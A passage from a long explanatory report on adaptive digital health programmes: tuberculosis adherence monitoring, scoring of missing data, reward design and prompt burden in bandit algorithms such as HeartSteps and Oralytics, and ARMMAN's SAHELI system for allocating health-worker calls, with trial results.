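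The records don't establish that patients missed pills on only 2% of silent days, because staff relied on what patients told them and made 42% of their dose entries more than a week late. Alacapa and colleagues also warn that busy staff may be tempted to record doses in the calendar without clear confirmation. In a Ugandan trial, *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB* reports a median adherence of 58% based on patients' own calls and 99% once staff had added doses. An algorithm would therefore detect a serious adherence problem if trained on the first figure, but no need to intervene if trained on the second.

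### Why most alarms are false

Flags are so often wrong partly because most patients are taking their medicine. In an invented example, 100 of a programme's 1,000 patients are dropping out of treatment. A detector catches 80 of them (80%) and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900 (15%), so only 80 of its 215 flags (37%) are right. If just 20 patients were dropping out, only 16 of the same detector's 163 flags (10%) would be right.

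Real detectors can be much less accurate than this. Killian, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data*, used the records of nearly 17,000 99DOTS patients in Mumbai to train a neural network to predict which patients would soon have missed at least four daily calls in a week. When they set it to catch 80% of these patients, it wrongly flagged 41% of the rest. The rule then in use, which counted the previous week's missed calls, wrongly flagged 63%. At a false-alarm rate of 41%, the invented programme would wrongly flag 369 people, and 18% of its flags would be right.

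Those rates also measure missed calls, not missed pills. Almost 15% of the Mumbai patients with a known outcome called on fewer than a quarter of their treatment days and still completed treatment or were cured. The number of calls they missed in the first week barely helped identify them. The number of doses a health worker entered by hand that week was a better predictor, and these patients were concentrated at certain clinics. This suggests that their low call rates were often due to how a clinic worked.

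A false alarm takes up staff time, and in Mumbai one health worker might look after more than 100 patients. It can also compromise the patient's privacy. Ugandan patients interviewed for *The feasibility, acceptability, and preliminary impact of real-time monitors and SMS* worried that the technology could reveal that they had tuberculosis. A home visit is harder to hide than a text. A patient who gets a reminder for a pill she has already taken may doubt her memory and take a second one. Zary and colleagues add that staff who see too many false flags may start to ignore the data, including the correct flags.

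In the invented programme, the detector also misses 20 people who are dropping out. Nobody calls them, and health workers who see a clean record may be less likely to ask how they are doing. A missed tuberculosis patient may relapse and infect others, so a miss can do far more damage than an unnecessary call. With a walking app, the unnecessary call may do more harm.

A more sensitive detector catches more patients, but false alarms also rise quickly. To catch 90% of its target patients, the Mumbai network had to flag 61% of the others. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Texting several hundred people unnecessarily may be tolerable, but visiting them at home would use up time needed for the real cases.

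### Silence as training data

A learning algorithm needs a reward for each decision it trains on, so when an outcome is missing, the designers have to choose a number for the reward or leave that decision out. Neither choice does much harm if outcomes are missing by chance, but problems arise when the probability that an outcome is missing depends on its value, which statisticians call data "missing not at random".

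Gaps in adherence data are often related to patients' health and wealth. *Risk factors for poor engagement with a smart pillbox adherence intervention* found that, in Ethiopia, patients with HIV had a 28% higher rate of days without a pillbox signal than other patients. The wealthiest patients had a 21% lower rate than the poorest. In the diabetes programme, Nelson and colleagues found that people who started with worse blood sugar or worse adherence answered slightly fewer texts.

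Another invented example shows how much can depend on the scoring. A programme sends message A to 100 patients and message B to another 100, and asks whether they took their pills. Sixty people answer message A, and 48 of them say yes. Ninety answer message B, and 63 say yes. In this example, everyone who answers is honest.

| How the programme scores silence | Success rate, message A | Success rate, message B |
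|---|---|---|
| As failure | 48% | 63% |
| As neutral (left out) | 80% | 70% |
| As success | 88% | 73% |

The algorithm would choose B under the first rule and A under the other two. The data don't show which choice is right. If message A was blunt, and 30 of the 40 people who didn't answer it had stopped taking their pills and felt ashamed, then only 58% of its group took them and B was probably better. But if a network fault blocked those 40 people's replies and 36 of them took their pills, then 84% of the group did and A was better.

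The rule a system uses to score silence biases it in a predictable direction over time. If silence counts as failure, the software will treat people with unreliable phones as non-adherent and may prompt them more. If the software ignores silence, it will learn only from people who respond. Counting silence as success is the most dangerous rule, because messages that drive people away then earn a high reward.

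Filling gaps in the data with estimates, which statisticians call imputation, can hide the problem. Zhao warns that imputation may erase the information a gap carries or create a course of illness that never happened. A safer design keeps "no data" as a separate category. ADAPT does something similar, since its summary of Ruth's state includes the days she wore her band and the surveys she completed.

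Health workers' efforts to help patients can also distort the data. In Mumbai, they texted, rang and visited patients who had stopped calling, but rarely recorded it. If a patient misses a week of calls, then calls every day after a health worker visits, the record shows only a bad week followed by a good one. A model trained on many such records will predict that patients who have a bad week recover without help, and will rank them low for a visit. Killian and colleagues point out that this model could predict accurately and still take help away from the people who benefit most from it.

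The researchers could not recover the missing records of home visits, so they worked out when visits were unlikely. The 99DOTS dashboard put patients on high alert once they had missed four of the past seven calls, and the researchers assumed that only those patients got visits. They then trained their model on patients who were not yet on high alert to predict who would reach that level within a week. If the assumption holds, any visit came after the alert and could not have affected whether the patient reached it.

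In a test on past records, the model found 248 of the patients who later reached high alert, while the rule that counted missed calls found 204 at the same rate of false alarms. The method's accuracy depends on how well the assumption about visits holds. The method also leaves the effects of calls and texts in the data, so it can't show whether a patient would manage without them. At the time of the paper, no clinic had used the model.

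### What patients replied to the Nudge trial

In the Nudge trial, texts made no significant difference to refills over a year. The trial also recorded which patients replied. Patients could reply DONE if they had refilled, answer the chatbot with a number, write their own message, or send STOP to leave. Of the 6,948 patients in the groups that got texts, 3,262 replied at least once. Of these, 1,963 gave only standard answers, 843 wrote something else and 456 sent STOP.

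People who sent STOP had medicine available on 67.5% of days over the year, compared with 55.9% for those who never replied and 72.1% for those who gave standard answers. After adjusting for age, illnesses and other differences, Zucker still found a gap of almost ten percentage points between those who opted out and those who stayed silent. A programme that recorded STOP as a treatment failure would have been wrong about many of the people who sent it.

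The link between replying to texts and adherence doesn't show that replying improves adherence. Organised people may both answer texts and collect their pills, and a patient who texts DONE is reporting a refill, so the two measures partly overlap. Patients who didn't reply still had medicine on more than half of all days, so silence is a reason to find out more rather than to assume that a patient isn't adhering.

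### Asking, pausing and checking

Without asking the patient anything, software can check when a device last connected, how much battery it had, and whether the medical record shows a hospital stay or a cancelled prescription. The type of device also matters. The ASCENT pillboxes stored each opening and uploaded it when the connection returned, but a text that failed to arrive was lost. If a pillbox has since reconnected, a day with no recorded opening is therefore better evidence of a missed dose than a missing text is.

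The next step is to ask the patient, in a way that makes it easy to answer honestly. Research on receptivity, meaning a person's willingness and ability to act on support at a given moment, offers one way to do this. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week study that prompted 70 students every hour between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. with small tasks, such as a short walk. The students could answer yes, no, or "Yes, but not feasible right now". The third answer let them show that the timing was wrong rather than the suggestion, which can't be learned from silence or a plain "no". Evenings were the most feasible time, and the students were more willing when walking or eating.

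This is weak evidence about patients, since the students only had to say whether they would do the task. Sahu and colleagues also excluded four people who answered fewer than 20 prompts, the kind of people an adherence programme most needs to understand.

Patients' free-text reports could reveal more. In *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, Karine and Marlin (2025) let a language model block a walking prompt when someone reported a problem such as a twisted ankle. This improved results, but only in a simulation in which another language model wrote the patients' reports. Real patients are vaguer, and those who have stopped answering won't send a report.

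There is better evidence that patients report more side effects when they have an open channel for doing so. Mohamed, Zary and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes*, pooled six randomised tuberculosis trials and found that the odds of a reported side effect or other adverse event were 57% higher with digital tools than with standard care. The most likely reason is that patients could mention problems more easily, though the pooled figure can't prove this.

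A pause button would let a patient say "I'm in hospital until Friday" or "my doctor has stopped this drug" without leaving the programme. In the Nudge trial, the only standard way to halt the messages was to send STOP. The closest test of a gentler option was in the diabetes programme, which offered people fewer texts after six months. Of the 213 who got the offer, 119 accepted, and they went on to answer about as reliably as those who kept the daily texts. Because people chose for themselves, this doesn't prove that the option kept anyone engaged, but it suggests that offering one is low-risk. A pause with a reason and an end date would also give the algorithm the cause of a patient's silence and its expected length.

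The last remedy is to have a person check before the programme escalates to a home visit or a call to a relative. In the diabetes study, an assistant rang patients who had not replied for two weeks and asked only whether the texts were working, so as not to press them to respond. If the texts were working, the assistant did not ring again. This protects patients from pressure, but in tuberculosis programmes it would leave too many people untreated.

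Human follow-up on its own has not been enough to improve tuberculosis outcomes. In the four ASCENT trials outside Ethiopia, staff responded to silence with reminders, then calls, then visits. KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation's *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025) reports no significant difference from standard care in deaths, failed treatment and other poor outcomes. Standard care usually meant watching patients take their pills, which is a demanding comparison. Slow follow-up may also have contributed to this result, since staff recorded half of the manually entered doses at least four days late for label users and six days late for pillbox users.

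A check works best when it is quick and adds new evidence. Phone calls to patients in India cleared many false alarms, but they also cleared 16 patients whose urine showed no drug. Thomas and colleagues recommend studying urine tests for routine monitoring. A urine test takes far more effort than a text, so programmes could keep it for patients whose silence is still unexplained after someone has checked the device, looked at the medical record and asked the patient.

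## Reward design and the burden of repeated prompts

When a patient goes silent, asking what has happened is often worthwhile, but each question takes up some of her attention, as do reminders and walking suggestions. The benefit of a prompt may appear within half an hour, while the burden builds up over weeks. An algorithm that learns only from the half hour after each prompt can send far too many prompts while appearing to do well by its own measure.

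### Thompson sampling

Most learning algorithms in health-app trials are contextual bandits. Gonzalez and colleagues report that these algorithms most often use Thompson sampling, which sends a prompt with a probability equal to the probability that it would help. ADAPT uses a closely related algorithm that counts how many of its estimates favour sending a prompt.

Thompson sampling starts from a model of the reward:

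expected reward = baseline + A × effect

A is 1 if the software sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline is the outcome without a prompt, such as the number of steps a patient would take anyway, and the effect is the change the prompt causes. Both can depend on the situation, such as where the patient is and how many prompts she has had recently.

The algorithm doesn't know the effect, so it keeps a probability distribution over it, usually a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability of sending, p, is the share of that curve above zero:

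p = P(effect > 0) = Φ(m / s)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The baseline cancels out because it is the same whether or not the software sends a prompt.

In an invented example, the reward is the logarithm of a patient's steps over the next half hour, so an effect of 0.05 means about 5% more steps. Data from earlier patients suggest a mean effect (m) of 0.05, with a standard deviation (s) of 0.10. The ratio m / s is 0.5, so the algorithm sends a prompt 69% of the time. Two weeks later, the patient's own data give an estimate of −0.05, with the same standard deviation. The algorithm averages the two estimates, weighting each by 1/s². The weights are equal, so the new mean is zero and the probability of sending a prompt falls to 50%. If further data bring the mean to −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the probability falls to 5%.

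Designers usually keep p further from 0 and 1 than that. The second version of HeartSteps, which Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) describe in *Personalized HeartSteps*, has five decision points a day and keeps p between 10% and 80%. As in ADAPT, the limits keep the algorithm trying both actions, but the lower one also means that someone who is available at all five decision points and never responds will still get a suggestion every two days on average.

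A wrong baseline can also bias the algorithm's estimate of how prompts affect behaviour. If a patient walks less after an injury and the model doesn't account for this, the algorithm may attribute the drop to the prompts. HeartSteps reduces this risk by estimating the effect with A − p instead of A, where A is whether the software sent a prompt and p is the probability that it would. Once p is set, this difference depends only on the random draw, so errors in the baseline tend to cancel out, provided the model of the effect itself is right.

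### When the reward rises and health does not

Thompson sampling maximises whatever reward its designers choose, and some rewards favour sending messages almost regardless of the patient's health. If the reward is an answered message, sending nothing always scores zero, while sending a message scores zero or more. The algorithm will therefore send as many prompts as its limits allow to anyone who occasionally replies. Rewarding app opens creates a weaker form of the same bias, since notifications encourage people to open the app.

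A proxy can also stop working partway through a programme. In LowSalt4Life 2, which uses app opens as the reward, people may at first need the app to find lower-salt food, so opening it is a reasonable sign that they are trying. By the last month, someone who has learned what to buy may choose well without opening it. The algorithm would record this as a failure and send fewer notifications, even if an occasional reminder would help maintain the habit. Gonzalez and colleagues foresaw the problem and accepted it, because fewer notifications would also reduce habituation and burden.

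Step counts reflect health more closely than app opens do, but a reward based on them can still mislead. PEARL's reward covered only the day after each nudge. If Monday's nudge leads someone to take Tuesday's walk a day early, the algorithm attributes the extra steps to Monday's message and the missing ones to Tuesday's. It may then choose Monday's theme more often, although the person has walked no further over the week.

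The designers of Oralytics, an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth, built a safeguard into their measure. An electric toothbrush records each session, and Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

B is the brushing time in seconds and P is the time spent pressing too hard. The score is capped at 180, so the algorithm is not rewarded for encouraging over-brushing. However, the score does not account for whether the patient reached every part of the mouth, because the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of pilot sessions. Two minutes of gentle brushing on the front teeth alone would score 120, the same as two minutes of gentle brushing across the whole mouth.

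Designers could instead judge a policy by the final health result. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) proposes a way to do this with data from a completed micro-randomised trial. The method evaluates a new policy by giving more weight to participants whose prompts happened to resemble those the policy would have sent.

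Each participant's weight is the product of one factor per decision point, so it can become very large. For example, in a ten-day trial with six decisions a day, a hypothetical factor of 1.2 at every decision would give a weight of about 56,000, and one such participant could dominate the result. Wolf and colleagues limit this by pulling the earlier factors towards 1, which means they evaluate a slightly different policy. The method can improve the programme for future patients, but the results come too late to help the people in the trial.

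### Why a bandit sends too many prompts

Trella and colleagues assume that a brushing prompt may improve the next session or do nothing, but won't make that session worse. If so, a bandit algorithm whose reward is brushing quality can't increase its expected reward by withholding a prompt. The harm comes later, when the patient is annoyed or no longer notices the messages, and the algorithm doesn't link this to the prompts it sent the week before.

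An algorithm that plans ahead tries to maximise a longer sum:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 the algorithm is an ordinary bandit. At γ = 0.9 the reward ten steps after the next one counts for 35% of its value. Wolf and colleagues note that designers of health apps have little evidence to guide this choice. In simulations for ADAPT, where each discounting step is a week, Liu and colleagues got better results over 36 weeks with γ = 0.9 than with γ = 0.5, which gives almost no weight to rewards more than two weeks away.

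Planning further ahead also requires more data, because the algorithm has to learn how each prompt changes the patient's later responses. A trial may provide only 100 or 200 decisions per person, most of them followed by noisy measurements. Many designers therefore keep the simpler bandit and adjust it to account for the burden of repeated prompts.

### The fading response in HeartSteps

The first HeartSteps trial measured how quickly prompts lose their effect. It lasted six weeks, and Liao and colleagues used data from 37 inactive adults. Five times a day, the software had a 30% chance of sending an activity suggestion. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* explains that some suggestions proposed a walk of about ten minutes, while others were meant to interrupt sitting.

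According to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a suggestion raised the average step count by 24%, but people responded mainly at the beginning. Since 24% is an average over six weeks, the gain must have been larger at first and smaller by the end, so a two-week trial of the same app would have overestimated the benefit. The protocol reports a similar decline in a six-week study that sent DIAMANTE's motivational texts to students.

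Liao and colleagues also found that after a period of frequent suggestions, the next one appeared to have a smaller effect and later step counts appeared to be lower. A response can fade for other reasons, such as bad weather or boredom with a new wristband. But the software sent the suggestions at random, so the periods of frequent suggestions were not a reaction to anything the participants did. This makes repetition a likelier cause, though with so few people the size of its effect is uncertain.

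### Putting a price on each prompt

For the second version of HeartSteps, Liao and colleagues turned recent suggestions into a number that they call the dosage. At each decision point, the software updates it:

new dose = 0.95 × old dose + 1 if the person has had a suggestion since the last decision point

With five decision points a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in the dose in just under three days. Someone who gets one at every point will approach a dose of 20, and someone who gets one a day will average about 4. The dose also includes separate messages about sitting too long, which interrupt the person even though the learning algorithm doesn't control them.

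Every night, the software uses a simplified model of the future to estimate how much a suggestion at each dose would reduce later rewards. It then sends a suggestion only with the probability that the immediate effect exceeds this loss, which Liao and colleagues write as η:

p = P(effect > η)

In the invented example, where the effect has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, an ordinary bandit sets η to zero and sends a prompt with a probability of 69%. A loss of 0.04 would lower that probability to 54%.

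Liao and colleagues tested this design on simulated versions of the 37 participants in the first trial, and it earned more reward than a standard Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of them. The standard bandit also lacked the protection against a wrong baseline, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from counting burden.

The eight-person pilot exposed two weaknesses. One person responded strongly to the suggestions at first and received many. The response began to weaken around 10 July, but the probability of sending didn't start to fall until 16 July. Another person didn't respond, and the estimated effect dropped below zero, yet the probability of sending stayed between 20% and 40%. With five decision points a day, that person would get one or two useless suggestions daily if always available. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too many for an app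 designed for long-term use, and began revising the algorithm.

Oralytics subtracts the cost of a prompt directly from the reward:

reward = Q − C

The cost C is zero if the software sends no prompt. If it sends one, C depends on how well the patient has brushed over the past week and on the share of decision points at which she got a prompt, with recent days counting slightly more. The 2022 design adds 100 to the cost if her average brushing quality is above 111 and she got prompts more than half the time. It also adds 100 if she got them more than 80% of the time, however well she brushes.

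Suppose a patient who brushes well got prompts at 60% of recent decision points. Another prompt incurs a penalty of 100, so sending it raises the reward only if it improves the session by more than 100 seconds. If she got prompts at more than 80% of those points, the penalty is 200. Since Q cannot exceed 180, no improvement could offset it. The penalty therefore works almost like a frequency limit for people who already brush well, and restricts prompts less for those who don't.

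Trella and colleagues chose the two penalties by simulation. In every setting they tried, the version with no penalty led to the worst brushing. This is limited evidence because they programmed the simulated patients to tire under exactly the conditions that trigger the penalty, which are when good brushers are prompted more than half the time or anyone is prompted more than 80% of the time. The simulations therefore show that the penalty helps if patients tire as its designers expect, but not whether real patients do, since the brushing data behind them came from 13 people who had never received a prompt.

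### Rest days and hard limits

A programme can also limit the number of prompts, which reduces burden without having to estimate it. Oralytics, like ADAPT, allows at most two prompts a day. These limits are easy to explain to patients and to audit, and they still work if the algorithm's estimates are wrong. However, neither a limit nor a dose variable accounts for messages from other sources, such as a pharmacy, a clinic and an insurer, which may all contact the patient on the same morning.

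Piette, Farris and colleagues (2014), in *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support*, simulated what rest days might achieve. Without help, the 60 simulated patients took their medicine on 57% of days. A message could improve this if it addressed the patient's reason for missing doses. Patients who had received messages on both of the previous two days counted as fatigued. Each fatigued day cut the effect of a message by 5%, and each day without fatigue restored 10%.

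With daily messages, adherence rose and then fell back to about 57%, whether the messages were random, simple reminders or tailored to each patient. With a learning algorithm that could skip days, adherence reached 70% after 180 days. The algorithm had learned to send two messages and then skip a day.

However, none of the other schedules included a day off. All the simulated patients tired at the same rate, so a fixed rule of sending the tailored messages for two days and then skipping a day might have done nearly as well without any learning. Learning would help more if patients tired at different rates, as real ones probably do. The simulation also understated the risks of fatigue, because tired patients ignored the messages but never left the programme or turned against the treatment.

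### A model of the patient's capacity

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model burden in the patient instead of adding a charge to the reward. They describe each person by a single number x, the capacity to engage with treatment on a given day. Tomorrow's capacity depends on today's, on whether the software sent a prompt and on whether the patient complied:

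x tomorrow = a × x today + b × prompt + c × complied + noise

Prompt and complied are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of today's capacity, high or low, carries over to tomorrow. A negative b means that the prompt itself is tiring. A positive c means that complying builds a habit or confidence, and a negative one means that it wears the patient out. If the software sends a prompt, the probability of complying follows a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1:

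P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + μ))

The offset μ makes some requests easier than others.

This example uses invented values (a = 0.9, b = −0.3, c = 0.2 and μ = 0) and ignores the noise. A patient who starts at x = 0 has a 50% chance of complying with the first prompt. An ignored prompt lowers her capacity by 0.3, and one she complies with lowers it by 0.1. For simplicity, the calculation uses the average of these two drops, weighted by her chance of complying, q.

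With daily prompts, capacity falls until natural recovery offsets the loss from the next prompt, which happens when x = 0.9x − 0.3 + 0.2q, or x = −3 + 2q. The solution is x ≈ −2.9, where the logistic curve gives q ≈ 5%. With a prompt every third day, capacity has two more days to recover, so the equation becomes x = 0.81 × (0.9x − 0.3 + 0.2q), which gives x ≈ −0.7 and q ≈ 33%.

| Schedule | Compliance with each prompt | Actions per day |
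|---|---|---|
| Every day | 5% | 0.05 |
| Every second day | 23% | 0.12 |
| Every third day | 33% | 0.11 |
| Once a week | 45% | 0.06 |

In the long run, sending a third as many prompts produces twice as many actions. Compliance is highest with weekly prompts, but these produce only about half as many actions as prompts every second or third day, so compliance alone would be a poor guide to the best schedule.

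Daily prompting produces 2.6 actions in the first week, compared with 1.4 for prompts every third day. The two schedules produce about the same number in the third week, and the slower schedule takes seven weeks to catch up in total. With these values, a six-week trial that counted actions would lead to choosing the wrong schedule.

The best schedule also depends on the patient. If c were 0.6 instead of 0.2, complying would build more capacity than the prompt used up. With daily prompts, a patient who started just above x = 0 would then settle at 93% compliance, and one who started just below it would settle at 7%. A programme that sends everyone a daily prompt could help the first patient form a habit but lead the second to disengage.

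### When simple rules are enough

Pulick and colleagues used a micro-randomised trial in 16 office workers to get plausible values for their model. Every working hour for up to four weeks, the software chose at random between no message, a prompt to stand and a prompt to take a short walk. In the fitted model, both prompts appeared to lower capacity, the walking prompt more than the standing one, and complying appeared to raise it. These estimates are quite uncertain.

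The researchers drew 100 simulated patients from the model and tested several ways of choosing a daily recommendation over two years. They compared their own algorithm, which learns each patient's values and plans ahead, with a bandit that ignores later effects, two general-purpose learning algorithms, and rules that always recommend the same action. They also added an invented motivating message, which had no direct health benefit but could raise capacity.

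A fixed rule or the short-sighted bandit was good enough for roughly 30% to 40% of the simulated patients, and for up to half in some settings. One recommendation was nearly always best for these patients, so there was little to plan. In the most extreme setting, walking earned twice the reward of standing and the extra message did not improve capacity. Always recommending a walk in that setting gave the typical patient a better result than the planning algorithm did.

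Planning mattered for the others, whose capacity changed more in response to prompts or took longer to recover. Pulick and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible policy, on a scale where choosing at random scores about 1. Among the quarter of patients whom each method served worst, the average shortfall was 0.17 for the planning algorithm, 0.46 for the next-best method and 0.58 for the short-sighted bandit. For the worst-served tenth, the fixed rules did no better than choosing at random. An average over all patients can hide these poor results, and the worst-served patients may include those most likely to give up.

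These results favour planning partly because the simulated patients behave exactly as the planning algorithm assumes. Pulick and colleagues say they did not use the office data to test their model against alternatives. They also applied values estimated from hourly prompts to daily ones, although burden may build up quite differently over days.

The model differs most from a real programme in assuming that the algorithm always observes x. Pulick and colleagues suggest measuring it with daily check-ins, but a check-in is another prompt, and patients with low capacity are probably the least likely to answer. The office trial did not measure capacity, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour and then gave the simulated algorithm perfect information about it.

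### The shortage of field evidence

Most of the evidence for burden-aware algorithms comes from simulations that rely on their designers' assumptions about how patients tire of prompts. Oralytics has gone further than most of these algorithms by running in a clinical trial. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that it ran for 70 days with each of 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The reward included an adjustment for the later effects of prompts. But every patient had the same algorithm, so the trial can't show whether that adjustment reduced annoyance or improved brushing.

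The algorithm also learned one set of effects from everyone's data, because 140 decisions per person were too few to learn from each patient separately. It could still respond to a patient's recent brushing and app use, but it could not learn that one patient tires after three messages and another after thirty.

ADAPT's model will include a separate path for burden. In the model, a suggestion can improve how Ruth feels about exercise within a week, but it can also make the app seem less useful to her, which would worsen her feelings about exercise a week or more later. Liu and colleagues found the signs of burden too weak and too rare to learn each patient's pattern, so they estimated that part of the model from an earlier trial and will keep it fixed. They will still update their estimate of how useful Ruth finds the app.

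Their simulations give little reason to expect a large gain. They compared five versions of the learning algorithm with software that randomly sends a suggestion half the time, and only one version did better. Its advantage was small unless they made the suggestions unusually effective. The simulated patients were based on 28 people from the earlier trial. The researchers had excluded eight others who provided too little data, some of whom may have found the programme most tiresome.

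ADAPT mainly compares patients who get the whole system with patients who don't, so it won't isolate the effect of accounting for burden. Isolating that effect would require a trial that gives patients the same messages under different frequency limits, runs for longer than the seven weeks in the worked example, and follows patients who switch the messages off.

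## Deciding which patients get human help

Automated messages cost almost nothing to send, so the main limit is how many a patient will tolerate. Phone calls from health workers take staff time, and most programmes have far more patients than their staff can call, so they have to choose which patients to call. The Indian charity ARMMAN, for example, has used an algorithm called SAHELI to make this choice.

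ARMMAN's programme, mMitra, sends each woman a weekly recorded message of one or two minutes, timed to her stage of pregnancy or her baby's age. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and around 22% drop out within three months. Health workers ring some women to encourage them to keep listening and to sort out practical problems. *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that SAHELI, the system that allocates these calls, had 1,000 a week to give out while about 20,000 women joined each month. At that rate, only about one new member in five could get a call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAHELI went into use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

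### Two states and four probabilities

SAHELI treats the problem as a restless bandit, a model for choosing a limited number of people to help in each period while everyone's state keeps changing, whether or not they get help. Health workers can make at most K calls a week. A woman is "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in the past week, and "not engaging" otherwise. The weekly reward is the number of women who are engaging.

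For each woman, the software estimates four transition probabilities, which are her chances of engaging next week from each of the two states, with and without a call. The table gives an invented example with two women, Asha and Bina, who have both stopped listening.

| State this week | Call? | Asha's chance of engaging next week | Bina's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not engaging | No | 0.50 | 0.10 |
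| Not engaging | Yes | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Engaging | No | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Engaging | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Finding the best possible schedule of calls for thousands of women would take far too much computing. SAHELI instead gives each woman a separate score, called the Whittle index after Peter Whittle, who proposed it in 1988. Imagine that the programme earned a payment λ for every week in which it did not ring a particular woman. If the payment were small, ringing her would still be worthwhile, and if it were large, it wouldn't be. The index is the payment at which the two choices are equally good:

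W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Q(s, no call) = R(s) + λ + γ × expected future value without a call

Q(s, call) = R(s) + γ × expected future value with a call

Here s is the woman's state, R(s) is this week's reward, and γ is the discount factor. Each week, the K women with the highest indices get the calls.

With only two states, the index works out as

W = γ × (rise in her chance of engaging) × (value of engaging rather than not engaging)

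A call raises Asha's chance of engaging by 0.30. Engaging is worth 1 in the first week and adds some value in later weeks, because a woman who listens now is more likely to listen next week. With γ = 0.9, the total value of engaging for Asha is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.5)), or 1.22, so her index is 0.9 × 0.30 × 1.22 = 0.33. The same calculation for Bina gives 0.9 × 0.05 × 2.17 = 0.10.

Asha gets the call, although Bina is worse off whether or not she is called. Even if Bina were certain to keep listening for good once she had started again, her index would be only 0.24. The index measures how much difference a call is likely to make, not how badly a woman needs the information.

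Women like Bina are common. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) classed 48% of the women in its trial as "non-recoverable", meaning that once they stopped listening, they had less than a 20% chance of starting again the next week without a call. The label is harsh, since some of these women may respond well to a call. In simulations that mixed such women with others who soon return unaided, an algorithm that looked only one week ahead could do worse than random calls, while the Whittle index, which plans further ahead, did well. Planning ahead can direct calls to women who would otherwise drop out, but only if the model predicts that a call will work.

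### Two trials of listening

Mate and colleagues randomised 23,003 women who joined mMitra in early 2021 to three groups. In one group, health workers rang the women with the highest indices. In another, they rang women in order of enrolment. Each of these groups got about 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach a fifth of its members. Women in the third group got a call only if they asked for one.

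The researchers counted "engagement drops" by working out how many fewer women were engaging each week than at the start, then adding up these shortfalls over the seven weeks. The group without calls had 1,944 drops.

| Comparison | Reduction in drops | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index against no calls | 32.0% (622 fewer) | 0.044 |
| Taking turns against no calls | 5.2% (101 fewer) | 0.740 |
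| Whittle index against taking turns | 28.3% | 0.098 |

Only the comparison with taking turns tests the algorithm, and it is the less certain of the index's two results. Mate and colleagues call it significant at a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The 32% figure also makes the change in listening sound larger than it was. Over seven weeks, 622 fewer drops means about 89 more women listening in an average week, or just over 1% of a group of 7,668.

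A later trial compared two ways of training the model. The two-stage method trains it to predict every woman's transition probabilities as accurately as possible, then ranks the women. Some of that training goes toward accuracy for women who will never be near the top of the list. Decision-focused learning trains the model on how well it chooses whom to call, so a prediction error matters most when it changes who gets a call.

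In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups. Two groups each got 300 calls a week for six weeks, with a different training method for each, and the third got none. Compared with no calls, decision-focused learning cut engagement drops by 31% (p = 0.024) and the two-stage method by 10% (p = 0.48).

This result is encouraging for decision-focused learning but raises doubts about the earlier finding. The two-stage method closely resembled the one that had cut drops by 32% in 2021, but this time its effect was indistinguishable from zero. The trial also had no group in which health workers simply helped patients in turn, so it can't show whether either method was better than doing that.

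The predictions were poor. After the trial, the researchers used the women's actual listening to work out who should have been on each week's list. Only 41% of the women chosen by decision-focused learning and 22% of those chosen by the two-stage method belonged on it. That benchmark is also rough, because it depends on a few weeks of data for each woman.

### Did the calls change health behaviour?

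Listening is a proxy for what ARMMAN wants, which is for women to look after themselves and their babies. A woman can hear a message about calcium without taking any. In the first attempt to measure this, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) surveyed women who had little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. Calls had added about seven seconds of listening per message, but overall survey scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). There was still no significant difference when the researchers included only those called women whose listening had improved, a choice that should have favoured the calls.

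A second study enrolled 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts and randomised them to a group eligible for calls or a control group. The software also listed the control women it would have chosen for calls, so that the researchers could compare them with the women it did choose. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman was in then rang 3,024 people and completed 1,554 interviews, or 51%.

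In their 2026 chapter, Verma and colleagues report significant improvement on three questions, and give these results:

| Answer | Control group | Called group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

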